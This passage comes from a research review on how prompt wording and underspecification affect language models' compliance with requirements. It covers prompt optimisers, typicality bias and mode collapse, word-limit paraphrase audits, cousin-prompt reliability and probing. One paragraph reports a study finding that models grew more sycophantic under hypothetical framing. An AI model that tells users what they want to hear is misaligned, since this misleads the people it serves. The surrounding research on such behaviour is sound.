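A human writer would probably show some of this decline too. About 11% of requirement pairs conflicted, meaning that stating one lowered compliance with the other by more than five points. For example, asking for an explanation that a beginner can follow reduced compliance with requirements to describe error handling or software libraries by as much as 41.1 points. The coding task also had a 500-word limit, which leaves little room for edge cases, side effects, dependencies, applications and a worked example.

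Stating a requirement in a long prompt still works better than leaving it out. In the health and lesson tasks, models met a requirement about 79% of the time when it was one of 19 in the prompt, compared with about 60% when the prompt omitted it. Compliance was near-perfect only when a requirement was stated alone.

Extra detail can also do another kind of harm. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) describes programming problems that models solved only after someone removed details from the prompt. Where deleting a constraint helped, the most common reason (39%) was that the constraint had led the model to read its input in the style of a well-known practice site, which did not fit the task. In another 35%, a numerical limit had led the model to use a memorised shortcut that did not apply. These percentages cover only the cases that improved, so they do not justify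 leaving out constraints in general.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* gives similar advice for a different reason. It tells developers not to carry over every instruction from older prompts, because instructions that earlier models needed can add noise and make answers mechanical. This advice mainly concerns instructions about how to do the work. A requirement such as a visa reminder describes the result, and the guide still recommends stating the constraints that matter.

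### Choosing what to state

If models meet some requirements by default and lose track of others in a long list, a good prompt should state only the ones that need stating. Yang and colleagues built two prompt optimisers to do this. These programs try out versions of a prompt and keep the one that scores best.

The researchers began with an existing optimiser, COPRO. A language model rewrites the prompt, the program runs the new version on 30 training examples, and a judge scores the outputs from 1 to 10 for how well they follow the prompt. The scores guide the next rewrite, and after nine versions the program keeps the best. One weakness of this method is that a single overall score doesn't show which requirement failed. Another is that an output can perfectly follow a rewritten prompt that has dropped something important.

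COPRO-R keeps the same loop but scores each prompt by the average share of requirements its outputs meet from the full list, including any the prompt no longer mentions. In one example, it turned a list of 19 requirements for explaining code into 14 numbered points in a logical order, merging some that overlapped, and compliance rose from 75.4% to 86.7%.

The second optimiser leaves the wording alone and searches for the best subset of requirements to state. With 19 requirements there are 2¹⁹, or 524,288, subsets, far too many to try. It therefore uses Bayesian optimisation, in which earlier results determine what to try next:

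1. Represent a prompt as a row of zeros and ones, r = (r₁, …, rₙ), where rᵢ is 1 if the prompt states requirement i and 0 if it doesn't.
2. Build that prompt, run it on the training examples and calculate f(r), the average compliance with all the requirements, including the unstated ones.
3. Divide the subsets tried so far into better and worse ones, and estimate how often each requirement appears in each group.
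4. Next, try a subset that resembles the better group and not the worse one. Repeat until the trials run out, and keep the r with the highest f(r).

Because f(r) includes unstated requirements, leaving one out of the prompt doesn't lower f(r) if the model meets it by default, and may help the model follow the others. The optimiser dropped 77.0% of format requirements, compared with 52.8% of requirements overall, which fits the earlier finding that models usually get format right without being told. Its choices were fairly stable across different sets of training examples, with an average overlap of 0.75 between the selected subsets, where 1 means identical.

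Yang and colleagues tested the optimisers on Llama-3.3-70B, starting from prompts with 19 requirements:

| Prompt | Code | Travel | Products | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.4% | 80.3% | 83.5% | 315 |
| OpenAI's prompt optimiser | 77.4% | 79.8% | 84.5% | 887 |
| COPRO | 80.4% | 78.5% | 86.8% | 264 |
| COPRO-R | 84.2% | 81.1% | 91.3% | 279 |
| Bayesian | 77.3% | 81.0% | 92.2% | 168 |

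COPRO-R improved on the original prompt by an average of 5.8 points and the Bayesian optimiser by 3.8, which average to the paper's overall figure of 4.8. The paper reports that the Bayesian optimiser shortened prompts by 43%, slightly less than the averages above give. On travel advice, both gains were under one point, smaller than the ordinary variation between prompts. On a website-building prompt that programmers had shared online, COPRO-R raised compliance from 44.1% to 53.5%, while the Bayesian optimiser reached 47.4% with 72% fewer tokens.

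Much of COPRO-R's advantage over plain COPRO comes from spending more, because checking 20 requirements separately costs far more than asking for one score. When Yang and colleagues gave both methods the same budget on the coding task, about five dollars a run, COPRO could try 60 prompt versions instead of nine and finished only 0.2 points behind. But COPRO took 2.8 times as long as COPRO-R, so detailed feedback still saves time.

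In *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, Han and Kim (2026) tested three other optimisers with Claude Haiku 4.5. In one task, the prompt asked the model to answer questions from several paragraphs, cite them, say when the answer was missing, keep the answer short and output only JSON. The optimisers were scored only on whether the answers were correct. Correct answers rose from 19% to between 41% and 54%, while valid citations appeared to fall by 11 to 42 points.

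Nearly all of that fall was an artefact of the 200-token limit on responses. The new prompts led the model to write out its reasoning first, and many responses reached the limit before the answer began. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, citations, admissions and length were about as good as before or slightly better. Outputs often broke the JSON rule under every prompt, but in different ways. With the original prompt, 82% wrapped the JSON in code-block markers, which a program can easily strip. With the new prompts, 26% to 62% put reasoning before the JSON, up from 3%. The optimised prompts kept the key phrase of the requirement in 61 of 63 cases, so this experiment provides little evidence about requirements that an optimiser deletes. When Han and Kim gave a score of zero to any output that broke a requirement, the prompts from two of the optimisers produced pure JSON more often, but correct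 answers fell by 6 and 14 points. The third optimiser kept the original prompt.

All of these methods need a list of requirements before they start. Neither COPRO-R nor the Bayesian optimiser can discover that travellers want visa reminders if visas aren't on the list. *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (2026) found that the performance loss from underspecified prompts could hardly be reduced without information from the user. It instead produced task-specific guidelines on what users should include. When users followed them, performance rose by 15% to 82% on average.

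### Where defaults come from

A model often fills in a missing requirement the same way every time. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) had models write ten programs for each underspecified coding task. Missing details made the programs 2.79 times as inconsistent on average. Yet on 50.3% to 73.0% of the tasks, depending on the model and the version of the benchmark, all ten programs behaved identically. On those tasks, a developer who ran the prompt repeatedly and compared the results would not have noticed that details were missing.

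Researchers call it mode collapse when a trained model concentrates on one or a few answers even though others would be as good. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) trace it to the people who rate answers during preference tuning. Psychologists have long found that people like text that is familiar and easy to process. If raters favour the more typical of two equally good answers, which Zhang and colleagues call typicality bias, tuning will teach the model to do the same.

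Their argument starts from the score r that a rater's preferences imply for answer y to prompt x:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x).

Here r_true is how good the answer really is, and π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the model gave the answer before tuning, which serves as a measure of how typical it is. The weight α is the strength of the bias, and ε(x) is noise that is the same for every answer to the prompt. Preference tuning looks for a new distribution π with a high average score, minus a penalty β for moving away from π_ref. The solution is already known:

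π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β).

Substituting the first formula into the second turns the bias term into a power of π_ref, and ε(x) cancels because it affects every answer equally:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ · exp(r_true(x, y) / β), where γ = 1 + α/β.

With no bias, α is 0 and γ is 1, so equally good answers keep their original proportions. Any positive bias raises γ above 1, which increases the share of the more common answer.

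Suppose a manager types "Show me sales by region and over time". Before tuning, the model produces one combined chart 60% of the time and two charts 40% of the time, and raters consider them equally good. If α is twice β, the exponent γ is 3. Cubing the shares gives 0.6³ = 0.216 and 0.4³ = 0.064, and dividing each by their sum, 0.28, gives 77% for one chart and 23% for two. After tuning, a manager who wanted two charts would get them about one time in four instead of two in five. With an exponent of 10, it would be about one time in 59.

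The same formula may explain why updates can overturn defaults. At an exponent of 10, a lean of 55/45 becomes about 88/12. If new training data shifts the underlying lean to 45/55, the output shifts to about 12/88, so a small change in the data produces a large change in behaviour. Yang and colleagues did not test this implication of the formula.

The example treats each reading as one answer, but the formula applies to individual answers, and each reading can have many. Suppose the 60% is spread over six versions of the combined chart at 10% each, and the 40% over two versions of the pair at 20% each. Cubing each probability gives a total of 6 × 0.001 = 0.006 for the combined chart and 2 × 0.008 = 0.016 for the pair. The two-chart reading then has 73% of the probability, so tuning can make the reading that was less common the default.

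### How well typicality bias explains them

To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs where both answers responded to the same prompt and had equal correctness scores, raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which model they used to measure typicality, and moving from one standard deviation below average typicality to one above raised an answer's chance of winning by 17 to 19 percentage points. In four other preference datasets, the preferred answer was the more typical one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. Those four are weaker evidence because they don't hold correctness equal and GPT-4 supplied the ratings for one.

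Another result suggests that tuning hides the alternatives without erasing them. Models kept answering California or Texas when asked to name a US state. When Zhang and colleagues instead asked Claude Sonnet 4 for a list of states with probabilities, the probabilities closely matched how often each state appears in a large body of web text. They turned this into a general technique, verbalized sampling, which asks for several answers with their probabilities. The technique helps, but the probabilities may not be the reason, since *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for all the answers worked about as well.

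It is harder to show that the bias is strong enough to cause the collapse. Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token, but their formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For an answer of 200 tokens, a weight of 0.57 on the average equals a weight of about 0.003 on the total. With β at 0.1, γ would be about 1.03, and a 60/40 split would become 60.3/39.7. Unless β is far smaller, the measured bias would hardly change the default for an answer of ordinary length. An exponent of 3 illustrates the mechanism but is not a measured value.

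Studies disagree about when in training the loss occurs. Zhang and colleagues measured how varied a 70-billion-parameter model's poems were at different stages of training. The score was 45.4% before any tuning, 20.8% after instruction tuning and 10.8% after preference tuning. About 70% of the loss therefore came before the model was trained on raters' preferences. But a review in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu in which instruction tuning preserved variety and preference tuning reduced it. The timing seems to depend on the model and the data. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models are more varied than the human text they should match, and that further tuning on examples can correct either too much or too little variety.

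Sharpening also doesn't explain the most extreme cases well. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) gave models prompts that called for an even choice among options, and more than 94% of calls returned the same one. In some cases, the model's internal scores favoured that option by odds of more than a million to one. Sharpening a 60/40 preference to those odds would take an exponent of about 35, and no exponent would break an exact tie. The paper attributes the effect to the stages of training that teach models to follow instructions.

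Some defaults come from particular training examples. When asked for a story, several models tend to write about a lighthouse and a character called Elias. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Hamilton and Mimno traced this habit in one open model to 3,053 stories in its tuning data. The model learned the default directly from those stories, so rater bias isn't needed to explain it. Typicality bias probably contributes to defaults, but the examples in instruction tuning look at least as important, and a developer who wants a different default might do better to start with those examples.

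## How a change of wording changes compliance

Stating a requirement usually makes a model more likely to meet it, but how much more likely depends on the wording. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured this with a simple requirement, an exact number of words. They phrased it in twelve ways and found that some versions worked less than half as often as others.

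### One word limit in twelve forms

Zhan and colleagues ran a paraphrase test in which they changed only the sentence that set the word limit. They prepared 100 short factual or explanatory requests, each with a target of 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. Every model answered each request three times under each wording, and a script counted the words in the whole output.

The main results cover eleven models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. With the plain instruction "Answer using exactly N words", 49.5% of outputs had the right length. The table shows how much each other wording raised or lowered that rate.

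| Instruction | Change in compliance (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words | +0.7 |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words | −2.6 |
| Your answer should consist of a total of exactly N words | −6.7 |
| Never use more or fewer than N words | −8.6 |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words | −10.4 |
| Your answer should have no length other than N words | −12.2 |
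| Avoid exceeding or falling short of N words | −15.2 |
| The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N | −18.2 |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N | −20.5 |
| Avoid an answer with a word count different from N | −23.9 |
| Use no word count except N | −30.5 |

The wordings come from three rounds of testing, and each change is relative to the plain instruction in the same round. Two wordings ("Your answer should consist of…" and "The total number of words…") come from a round with nine of the models, in which the plain instruction scored 54.9%. The first two changes in the table are small enough to be due to chance.

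Many of the failures were near misses. Given a five-word limit in the plain form, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered "Jupiter is the largest planet." When told to avoid any word count other than five, it added "here" to the end and went one word over. Other failures were much larger. Asked for gold's chemical symbol, GPT-5.5 gave a five-word sentence under the plain form but only "Au" under "Use no word count except N".

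Five annotators judged six of the wordings, and at least 90% of their judgments on each were that it required exactly N words. They agreed unanimously that both the plain form and "Your answer should have no length other than N words" required this, yet the models complied with the second 12.2 percentage points less often.

### Why negation is not the whole explanation

The drops in compliance don't fit an explanation based on negative words such as "avoid", "never" and "not", although language models have long had trouble with negation. "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words" contains a double negative and did not reduce compliance. "Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words" has both "avoid" and "not", and reduced it by at most a few points. "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N" has no negative word but reduced compliance by 18.2 points, nearly as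 much as the 20.5-point drop from another "avoid" wording.

Zhan and colleagues included the two longer positive forms to test the effects of length and of putting the target later in the sentence. They conclude that length, position, scope and negation all contribute. The evidence for position is weaker than it looks, because the number comes late in both forms. It is the tenth of eleven words in the form that lost 6.7 points and the last of twelve in the form that lost 18.2. Moving the number two words later seems unlikely to account for the 11.5-point gap.

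The results in the table may have another explanation. Apart from the plain form, only the three best-performing wordings contain the unbroken phrase "exactly N words". Every wording without it lost at least 8.6 points. The phrase itself may increase compliance, perhaps because training examples usually set such limits this way. Zhan and colleagues did not test this, and with only twelve wordings the pattern could have another cause. Researchers could test it directly by adding the phrase to one of the weak forms, as in "Avoid using anything other than exactly N words", and checking whether compliance recovers.

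Negation seems to matter for some other requirements. When the models had to use a given keyword exactly once, compliance across six models was 77.4% with a positive instruction, 55.3% with a direct prohibition and 44.3% with an "avoid" form. The models failed mainly by leaving the keyword out. In a count that added a seventh model, the share of outputs without the keyword rose from 22.8% with the positive form to 58.9% with "avoid". A plausible reason is that the models connected "avoid" with the keyword itself. When the requirement was looser, allowing any length from 8 to 12 words, "avoid" lowered compliance by only 8.8 percentage points.

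The JSON results in Zhan and colleagues' audit give little information about wording. They report that the effect reversed, with average compliance rising from 13.1% with the positive form to 20.6% with "avoid", but this was due to one model, GPT-4o mini, which went from 7% to 55%. Without it, the averages are 14.3% and 13.7%. Three of the other five models scored zero with the positive form, including two Claude models that scored zero with every wording. The Claude models' outputs could not be parsed as JSON, possibly because they wrapped it in code-block markers, as Claude Haiku 4.5 usually did in Han and Kim's experiment.

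### No wording is worst for every model

The effect of a change in wording varies widely among the eleven models, which the averages don't show. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 54.7% with the plain form to 4.7% with "Avoid using any number of words other than N", while Claude Opus 4.8 fell only from 82.3% to 79.0%. Opus 4.8 did much worse with other wordings, scoring 24.0% with "Use no word count except N" and 35.7% with "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N". It also lost 16 points with "Your answer should consist of a total of exactly N words", so even a wording that contains "exactly N words" can lower compliance in some models.

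These differences are large enough to change which model looks best. Zhan and colleagues ranked the eleven models separately under each wording. Under "Use no word count except N", 24.1% of the model pairs that had a clear winner in both rankings swapped places. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took first place from Opus 4.8, which fell to fifth. A company that chooses a model from a benchmark with a single template could pick the wrong one if its staff word their prompts differently.

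The set-up probably made the models look more fragile than they are in ordinary use. The researchers turned off GPT-5.5's reasoning, so it could not draft a sentence and count the words before answering. They also left two Gemini models out of the main results because the saved outputs were only about two to four words long whatever the target, and the software may have recorded the answers incorrectly. The comparison between wordings matters more than the absolute rates, because the researchers kept each model's settings the same across wordings.

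### Cousin prompts and reliable@k

Real users vary more than the wording of one sentence. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, tested what they call cousin prompts, which express similar intentions with small differences. They began with the 541 prompts of IFEval, the program-scored benchmark, and had a language model write nine cousins for each, three of each of these kinds:

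- **Rephrasing** changes the wording and keeps the task and the constraint.
- **Distractor addition** adds a further instruction that is compatible with the original ones. The program still checks only the original constraints.
- **Reconfiguration** changes a number or relation in the constraint, or sets the same constraint in a different task.

Another model checked every variant of a prompt for errors. It was given the scoring program's code so that it could compare what each prompt requested with what the program tested. In a trial with 900 deliberately flawed prompts, it identified 898.

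The score, reliable@k, gives a group of k prompts 1 if the model's outputs pass on all of them and 0 otherwise. In symbols,

reliable@k = 1 if passed(y₁) + … + passed(yₖ) = k, and 0 if not,

where yⱼ is the output for prompt j and passed(yⱼ) is 1 or 0. A model's overall score is the average over all groups. With k = 1 and only the original prompts, it is ordinary accuracy.

One of the original prompts asks for a blog post of at least 400 words about getting a good night's sleep. The word counts below are invented to show how the score works.

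| Version | Length requirement | Words written | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | At least 400 words | 430 | Pass |
| Rephrased as a request for a "blog-style article" | At least 400 words | 415 | Pass |
| With an added rule about blank lines between paragraphs | At least 400 words | 380 | Fail |
| Reconfigured | Around 450 words | 455 | Pass |

IFEval contains only the original, so it would record a full success. Average accuracy over the four versions is 75%, and reliable@4 is 0.

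Dong and colleagues tested 46 models. These are the strongest proprietary model, the strongest open one and the weakest:

| Model | IFEval accuracy | reliable@4, rephrasing only | reliable@10, all cousins |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 90.4% | 78.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 92.1% | 88.9% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0% | 41.4% | 22.2% |

The largest reported drop was for Qwen3-0.6B, whose score fell from 58.0% to 22.2%, a relative decline of 61.8%. GPT-5's score fell by 18.3% in relative terms.

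Each group includes the original prompt, so GPT-5's result means that in 17.5% of groups it passed the original and failed at least one of the nine cousins, possibly only one. A user who types a single version of the request would therefore see a failure much less often than 17.5% of the time. Requiring a model to pass all ten prompts also lowers its score steeply if it makes occasional errors. A model with a 95.9% chance of passing each prompt, regardless of wording, would pass all ten in a group only 0.959¹⁰ = 66% of the time. GPT-5 did better than that because its failures were concentrated in certain groups.

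Only the rephrased cousin prompts test paraphrasing, since the others add an instruction (distractors) or change the task (reconfigurations). Over three rewordings, GPT-5's score fell by 5.5 points and Llama-3.3-70B's by 3.2. Llama scored 80.0% with three distractors and 80.6% with three reconfigurations. Strong models thus handle ordinary rewording fairly well, but have more trouble when a prompt adds another rule or changes a number.

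A small change to a number in a prompt can affect whether a model complies. In a pilot experiment, Dong and colleagues gave the small model Qwen3-8B 48 writing tasks with word limits from 50 to 800 in steps of ten. Changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make many outputs fail, even though any text that meets the lower limit also meets the higher one.

As in the word-count audit, models that scored well on one wording were not always consistent across wordings. Gemma-3-27B ranked 17th among the open models on IFEval but 7th on reliable@10.

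Dong and colleagues also tried to make models more consistent. More reasoning usually helped, especially for GPT-5-mini, though it made Qwen3-32B less reliable. Training Qwen2.5-7B on additional cousin prompts raised its reliable@10 above 45%, while training on general instructions slightly lowered it. But the additional cousin prompts came from the same 541 original prompts as the test prompts, and the researchers removed only exact duplicates, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with those originals.

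The largest improvement came from generating several answers and using a program to pick one that passes. With three attempts per prompt, the small models Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B overtook Llama-3.3-70B with one attempt. The gains levelled off at around twelve attempts. This method works when code can check the requirement, as with a word limit, but would be much harder to use for a request such as "make the charts easy to compare".

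### When the answer survives and the format does not

Paraphrasing a prompt can break one part of the output and leave the rest intact. In *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, Maiti and Chowdhury had eight open models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, sort 4,000 news articles into four categories. The models had to return a JSON object with three fields: the category, a supporting phrase copied from the article, and three short "trigger terms", also copied from the article. They wrote a base prompt and three paraphrases of it, and ran each version three times.

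For seven of the eight models, the category under a paraphrase matched the category under the base prompt 83% to 96% of the time. The share of outputs that met the rules for the three fields was much less stable for some models:

| Model | Base prompt | Paraphrase 1 | Paraphrase 2 | Paraphrase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 43.2% | 43.5% | 42.4% | 40.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 51.0% | 8.8% | 15.2% | 44.7% |
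| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.3% | 0.7% | 58.0% | 8.1% |

Random variation between runs does not explain the collapse. When Maiti and Chowdhury ran the base prompt three times, Qwen2.5-7B gave the same result on this measure each time for 91.4% of the articles.

The presence or absence of the word "list" in the prompt probably explains Qwen's results. The base prompt and paraphrase 2 both state that the trigger terms must be "a list", while paraphrases 1 and 3 require only that the field contain three distinct pieces of text. In the failure that Maiti and Chowdhury print, Qwen chose the right category, Sports, but wrote the three terms one after another without the square brackets that mark a list in JSON.

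The two weak paraphrases also lack the phrase "valid JSON object", so we can't tell which omission caused the failures. Llama-3-8B failed on a different pair, including paraphrase 2, so the missing word doesn't explain its results. A competent programmer would have added the brackets under any of the four prompts, since JSON requires them for several values in one field. But two of the "paraphrases" removed a small piece of the specification, so the experiment partly tests the effect of omissions.

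People can easily remove a requirement by accident when they write paraphrases or tidy up a working prompt. For example, someone who shortens "a list of three items" to "three items" is unlikely to notice that they have removed the requirement for a list.

### Needing a keyword and ignoring one

Two opposite failures can both look like sensitivity to keywords. In the first, the model does what the user wants only when the prompt contains the expected term. For example, a manager gets linked charts by typing "dashboard" but not by typing "graphs that move together". In the second, a keyword has too little effect, and the model keeps doing the familiar task after the prompt has changed. For example, the manager asks for a table of sales by region and gets a bar chart.

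A researcher can test whether a model needs a keyword by replacing it with synonyms and checking whether the output gets worse. To test whether the model ignores the keyword, the researcher can instead replace it with a word that means something else and check whether the output stays the same.

Adding a phrase to a prompt can also show whether the phrase has any effect. In *Revisiting Compositional Generalization Capability of Large Language Models Considering Instruction Following Ability*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2025) gave 36 models sets of four words, such as "dog, catch, throw, frisbee". Half of the prompts asked for a sentence with all the words, and the other half added "in the specified order".

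| Model | Words all used and in order, without the phrase | With the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 19.0% | 74.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 25.6% | 50.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.6% | 23.4% |
| Mistral Large | 24.4% | 23.7% |

The phrase raised Llama-3.1-405B's score by 55 points but did not improve Mistral Large's. Size helps, but evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will respond to the phrase. Some of the models, all of which are now old, also wrote the same sentence when the requested order changed. Sakai and colleagues do not show that any model needs those exact words, because they did not try an equivalent such as "keep the words in this sequence".

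*Image-Space Rule Discovery* (Sugiyama, Oyama and Kataoka, 2026) reports a test in which the meanings of instructions were changed. The model tested was Nano Banana Pro, an image editor rather than a model that answers in text. It received pictures of worksheets with an instruction printed at the top, such as to put a red dot wherever two lines cross, and had to draw the answer on the worksheet. There were eleven tasks with four worksheets each, so every version of the instructions produced 44 outputs.

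| Change to the printed instruction | Followed the new instruction | Did the original task | Other result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword substitution | 20 | 12 | 12 |
| Changed role or order | 34 | 2 | 8 |

When the researchers paraphrased the instruction without changing its meaning, the editor did the intended task in 36 of 44 cases. But in over a quarter of the keyword cases, it still did the task that the instruction no longer described.

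The "keyword substitution" often changed more than a keyword. In one task, the researchers changed a single word of the paraphrase, from "dot" to "circle", and in another they changed "every black dot" to "only one black dot". Most of the other versions were new sentences, such as an instruction to mark the two ends of a line instead of its midpoint. The result therefore reflects changed instructions in general more than single-word changes. Of the 44 outputs, 20 were successes, which is compatible with a true success rate of about 32% to 60%. The uncertainty is probably greater because the outputs come from only eleven tasks.

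The editor followed the role and order changes much more often, and their wording may explain why. All eleven of those instructions explicitly rule something out, usually the original task or target, as in "not the crossing point itself". Only four of the eleven keyword substitutions do so. Sugiyama and colleagues did not isolate this difference, but it suggests a remedy. When a request departs from the usual task, the prompt can name that task and exclude it. A negative phrase may well have helped here, although several negative forms did harm in the word-count audit.

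The researchers also scrambled the word order of the instructions, and the editor still drew something in 35 of 44 cases. This is weak evidence that individual words prompt the edit, because the count includes any edit at all and a person could guess the task from most of the scrambled versions.

### Wording and behaviour that is a matter of degree

The effect of wording is harder to establish for behaviour such as flattery than for a word limit, which is either met or not, because the output varies from run to run and a judge has to score it. A small project in 2026 applied 26 kinds of rewording to tests of honesty, persuasion and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and ran them on 14 models. It found no consistent pattern across the tests or models. More capable models were not clearly steadier overall, and changes of tone or framing did not reliably have larger effects than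 typing errors.

The project used only two or three base prompts per test and four runs of each rewording, so it could easily have missed real patterns. In the sycophancy test, rewording the prompt changed almost all the models' scores by more than repeating the same prompt did. Framing a question as hypothetical made models more sycophantic, mainly the weaker ones, but with so many combinations of test, model and rewording, this effect could be a coincidence. The results are some evidence that wording affects these behaviours, but they give little basis for predicting how.

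### Are people just as sensitive?

Survey researchers have long known that people answer differently when the wording of a question or the order of its options changes. If people are as sensitive to these changes as models are, counting a model's sensitivity as a defect would be unfair.

In *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) gave people and five open models the same instructions to rate how offensive a text was or to name the emotion in it. For each task, they compared a base instruction with nine variations, including typos, reordered labels and a different set of labels. Ten people rated each text under each instruction, and each person saw only one version per task. Each model answered 100 times.

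Li and colleagues compared the answers using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of answers have the same distribution and grows as the distributions differ. The average was 0.32 for people and 0.22 for models. The higher average does not necessarily mean that people are more sensitive, because two groups of ten people will differ by chance even when they read the same instruction, whereas 100 answers per model give a much steadier distribution. Comparing how the divergence varies from one change of wording to another is more informative. The standard deviation was 0.03 for people and 0.14 for models.

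Some results from the offensiveness task show the difference:

| Change to the instruction | Divergence, range over five models | Divergence, people |
|---|---|---|
| Different conjunction between the labels | 0.03–0.10 | 0.31 |
| Typing error in the labels | 0.09–0.51 | 0.29 |
| Labels in reverse order | 0.18–0.48 | 0.32 |
| Set of labels with a different number of steps | 0.35–0.57 | 0.35 |

Changing a conjunction is very unlikely to have altered anyone's opinion of a text, so most of the 0.31 for people is probably sampling noise. Compared with that baseline, the other changes had very little effect on people. Changing the conjunction barely affected the models, but a typing error or a reversed list had a strong effect on some of them.

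Statistical tests showed that people's offensiveness ratings shifted when the researchers changed the set of labels, added definitions, requested a confidence score or reversed the labels. In the emotion task, renaming the labels affected people most, but typing errors in the labels and a request to be careful also had detectable effects. Li and colleagues conclude that typing errors and label order affect people less than they affect models. The data support this as a difference of degree, since both changes also affected people.

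The objection is therefore partly right. New labels change the question, and a model that answers differently is behaving much as people do. But the objection is a poor defence of a model that changes its answers because a label is misspelled.

This evidence also doesn't settle whether rewording affects how well people follow instructions such as word limits. Offensiveness and emotion are matters of opinion, so a change in the answers isn't necessarily an error, but the number of words in an answer doesn't depend on how the rule is phrased. Zhan and colleagues only asked people what the instructions meant, not to write answers. People who know the target is eight words can count them, so it would be surprising if their compliance fell by 20 or 30 points between one wording and another, but none of these studies measured this.

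## Where in the model the failure arises

When a model answers a vague prompt badly, it may have failed to infer what the user wanted, or it may have had the right information but failed to put it into the output. Researchers can seldom tell which from the output alone, so they examine the model's internal state as it reads the prompt. This requires the model's parameters, so the evidence comes from open models, most of them small.

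### Logits, probes and steering

A language model processes a prompt through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a long list of numbers called activations, which the next layer transforms. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's activations to calculate a score, or logit, for every token it could produce next. It then converts the logits z into probabilities with the softmax function:

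pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

Suppose a prompt contains a film review and ends with "All in all, the film was". The logits for the next word are 6 for "a", 2 for "positive" and 1 for "negative", and all other words have negligible probability. The three words then have probabilities of 97.6%, 1.8% and 0.7%. The model will almost always write "a", but a researcher who compares only the labels "positive" and "negative" will record its answer as "positive".

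A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on the activations from one layer. It calculates a weighted sum of the activations, w·h + b, and predicts one class if the result is positive and the other if it is negative. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes probes that tell true statements from false ones, which worked best on the middle layers of Llama-3-8B. A probe can succeed by detecting an incidental feature, so researchers often compare it with a classifier given only surface features, such as the number of words in the prompt in *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026).

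A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but the model may not use it. Steering tests whether changing the activations changes the output. While the model is running, the researcher replaces an activation vector h with h + αv, where v is a direction in activation space and α sets the size of the change.

### Ten wordings of each task

Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, used logits and probes to test whether underspecified prompts explain much of models' sensitivity to wording. They compared minimal prompts, which add only a few words to the text ("All in all, the film was"), with instruction prompts, which state the task and usually list the permitted answers ("Determine sentiment of the sentence using following options: negative; positive.").

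The researchers wrote or collected ten prompts of each kind for three datasets: SST2 (positive and negative film reviews), AG News (news articles on four topics) and MMLU (exam questions with four options). They tested a base version (only pretrained) and an instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-2-13B.

Pecher and colleagues scored the models in two ways. The first compares the probabilities of the permitted labels and takes the highest, however small it is. The second searches the text that the model writes for exactly one label. These are results for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, with the standard deviation across the ten prompts in brackets:

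| Dataset and scoring | Minimal prompts | Instruction prompts |
|---|---|---|
| SST2, label probabilities | 69.2% (7.3) | 85.4% (4.3) |
| MMLU, label probabilities | 43.6% (14.4) | 57.0% (0.6) |
| SST2, written answer | 4.1% (3.6) | 72.7% (21.3) |
| AG News, written answer | 3.5% (6.8) | 50.8% (9.4) |

Written answers to minimal prompts score very low partly because of how failure is defined. A model that continues "All in all, the film was" with "a delight" has followed the prompt, but the scoring program finds no label and counts a failure. Instruction prompts mostly fix this, though the deviation of 21.3 points on SST2 means their exact wording still matters a great deal.

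The MMLU result is the best evidence that omission causes the sensitivity. The paper's separate averages for prompts with higher and lower label probabilities, combined with the overall figures, imply that seven of the minimal prompts averaged 52.7% and the other three 22.4%, slightly worse than guessing. The gap between the two groups accounts for about 93% of the variance. Pecher and colleagues don't identify the three weak prompts, but exactly three of the ten they print stop after the question, without a lead-in such as "Answer:" or "I think it is". If those are the three, most of the apparent sensitivity to wording came from leaving out any sign that an answer should come next.

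### Low probabilities and the AG News exception

With minimal prompts, the labels often had very low probabilities. On SST2, Llama-3.1-8B gave "negative" an average probability of 0.6% and "positive" 1.9%, compared with 23% and 30% with instruction prompts. Pecher and colleagues call these values logits, but they are probabilities after softmax. They found that these probabilities correlated with accuracy at 0.757 for Llama-3.1, 0.532 for Llama-3.2 and 0.337 for Llama-2. Within each format, the group of prompts with above-average label probabilities was always more accurate than the other group.

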